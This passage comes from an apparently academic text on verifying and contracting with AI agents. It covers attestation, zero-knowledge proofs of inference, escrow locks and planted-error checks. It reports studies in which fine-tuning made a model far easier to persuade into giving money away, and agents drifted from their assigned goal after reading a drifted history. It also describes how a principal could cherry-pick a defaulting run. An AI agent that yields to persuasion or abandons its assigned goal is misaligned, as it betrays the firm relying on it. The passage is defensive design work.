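Attestation is evidence of which program is running. It usually relies on a processor that contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the processor loads the agent, it computes a fingerprint, a short number that in practice changes if anything in the agent's code, instructions or weights changes. It signs this fingerprint together with a random number that the firm has just sent, so that the principal cannot reuse an old answer. The firm checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the agent it tested.

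Hardware attestation convinces anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer and believes that nobody has tampered with the chip. A zero-knowledge proof of inference doesn't need a trusted chip. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and sends each reply with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it from a given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the reply, so the method is expensive for large models.

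Both methods can show the firm that it is dealing with the agent it tested, but not that the agent will resist persuasion. A valid proof confirms only which model is in use, even if that model gives in to every third message.

The evidence also has to cover everything the agent reads. If the firm had proof only about the weights, it could not tell whether the principal had added "do nothing once they have paid" to the instructions. The firm must see the whole input, or have proof that the input satisfies a rule the firm has agreed to.

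The principal could also exploit randomness. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce different replies. If the agent would default in 5% of runs, the principal could run it in private until it defaulted, then present that run with a valid proof. Sixty attempts would give him a 95% chance of at least one default. To prevent this, the firm and the principal could each contribute to the random numbers before the job starts, so that only one run is valid. The principal could still switch the machine off, which no proof can prevent.

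#### Updates and memory

An update changes the fingerprint, and the firm's earlier tests may no longer apply. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues from public collections, as a company might do to build a fundraising assistant. The dialogues contained nothing hostile, but they had almost no refusals. When the model played the holder, the share of its money that it gave away rose from 12% before the training to 84% after it. A standard safety test on harmful requests would not have detected the change, because nobody in the game asked for anything forbidden.

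Training can also improve resistance. When Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate two holders that never lost, it went from losing 95% of the time to losing 1%. So if the firm learns only that the agent was updated, it can't tell whether the agent has become easier to persuade.

The firm could require the principal to keep the same version until the job is finished. This is reasonable for a job that takes a few days, but not for a promise that lasts years, because the developer must be able to fix security flaws. The contract could instead list approved replacement versions, or entitle the firm to a refund if the version changes. By Nayebi's theorem, no program could examine every possible replacement and approve exactly the safe ones. A program that only compares a version's fingerprint with an approved list avoids this problem, though someone still has to decide what goes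 on the list.

An agent can also change while its weights stay the same, because it acts on its memory and on records of earlier work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that were told to maximise profit in a simulated stock market but were put under pressure to pursue something else. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal, apart from minor fluctuations. When models continued from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept closely to the original goal.

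If the firm's agent takes over a half-finished job, or reads notes it wrote after someone had misled it, it might behave differently even though a fingerprint of its weights would still match. The firm could ask for the job to start with an empty memory, or for the attestation to include the agent's notes.

### Simple locks and general agents

Attestation is most useful for a small program, because the firm can read the program and work out what it will do. A general agent can promise much more than such a program can enforce, and the firm can prove much less about it:

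| Promise in the data-cleaning trade | What decides whether it is kept | What the firm can establish before paying |
|---|---|---|
| The firm gets its 6 back if no file arrives by Friday | A short program that holds the money | The refund will happen, whatever anyone writes to the agent |
| The file has no duplicate rows and uses one date format | A program that inspects the file | The agent isn't paid unless both conditions are true |
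| The agent corrects misspelled names | A model that reads each row | The error rate on rows like those it tested |
| The agent cleans the data as a careful person would | The agent's judgement throughout the job | The agent's test record, and that the tested version is running |

Even a simple condition needs careful wording. A program that checks only for duplicate rows would accept an empty file, so it must also check that every customer number in the original still appears. Each added condition rules out another bad result but makes the program longer and harder to check.

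The firm can combine a lock with a general agent. Suppose the parts of the job that a program can check are worth 7 to the firm and the rest is worth 3. The firm puts the price of 6 in escrow, and the program releases it when the checkable parts are complete. The firm then gains 1 even if the agent skips everything else, and 4 if the agent does the whole job. It can make the trade without trusting the agent, and a hostile message can reduce its gain by at most 3. At a price of 9, the firm would need the agent to do the remaining work with probability at least two thirds, compared with 0.9 without the lock.

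The firm can also set up a check on some work that needs judgement. Before sending the file, it could add 20 misspelled names and keep a secret list of the corrections. A program then releases the payment only if the agent fixed at least 18 of the 20. An agent that corrects 95% of all errors would pass about 92% of the time, while one that corrects only half would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. The program doesn't read messages, so persuasion can't affect whether it releases the payment.

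The planted errors must look like real ones, or the agent could fix only those. The principal also needs protection against a firm that plants errors nobody could correct. The firm could give him a fingerprint of its list of errors before the job and the list itself afterward, so he can check that the list hasn't changed and that the errors were fair.

This method works only for kinds of error the firm can think of beforehand. Firms hire a general agent partly because the agent may notice a problem nobody expected, such as two columns swapped halfway down the file. The agent can promise to report such problems, but the firm can't write a complete test for them in advance.
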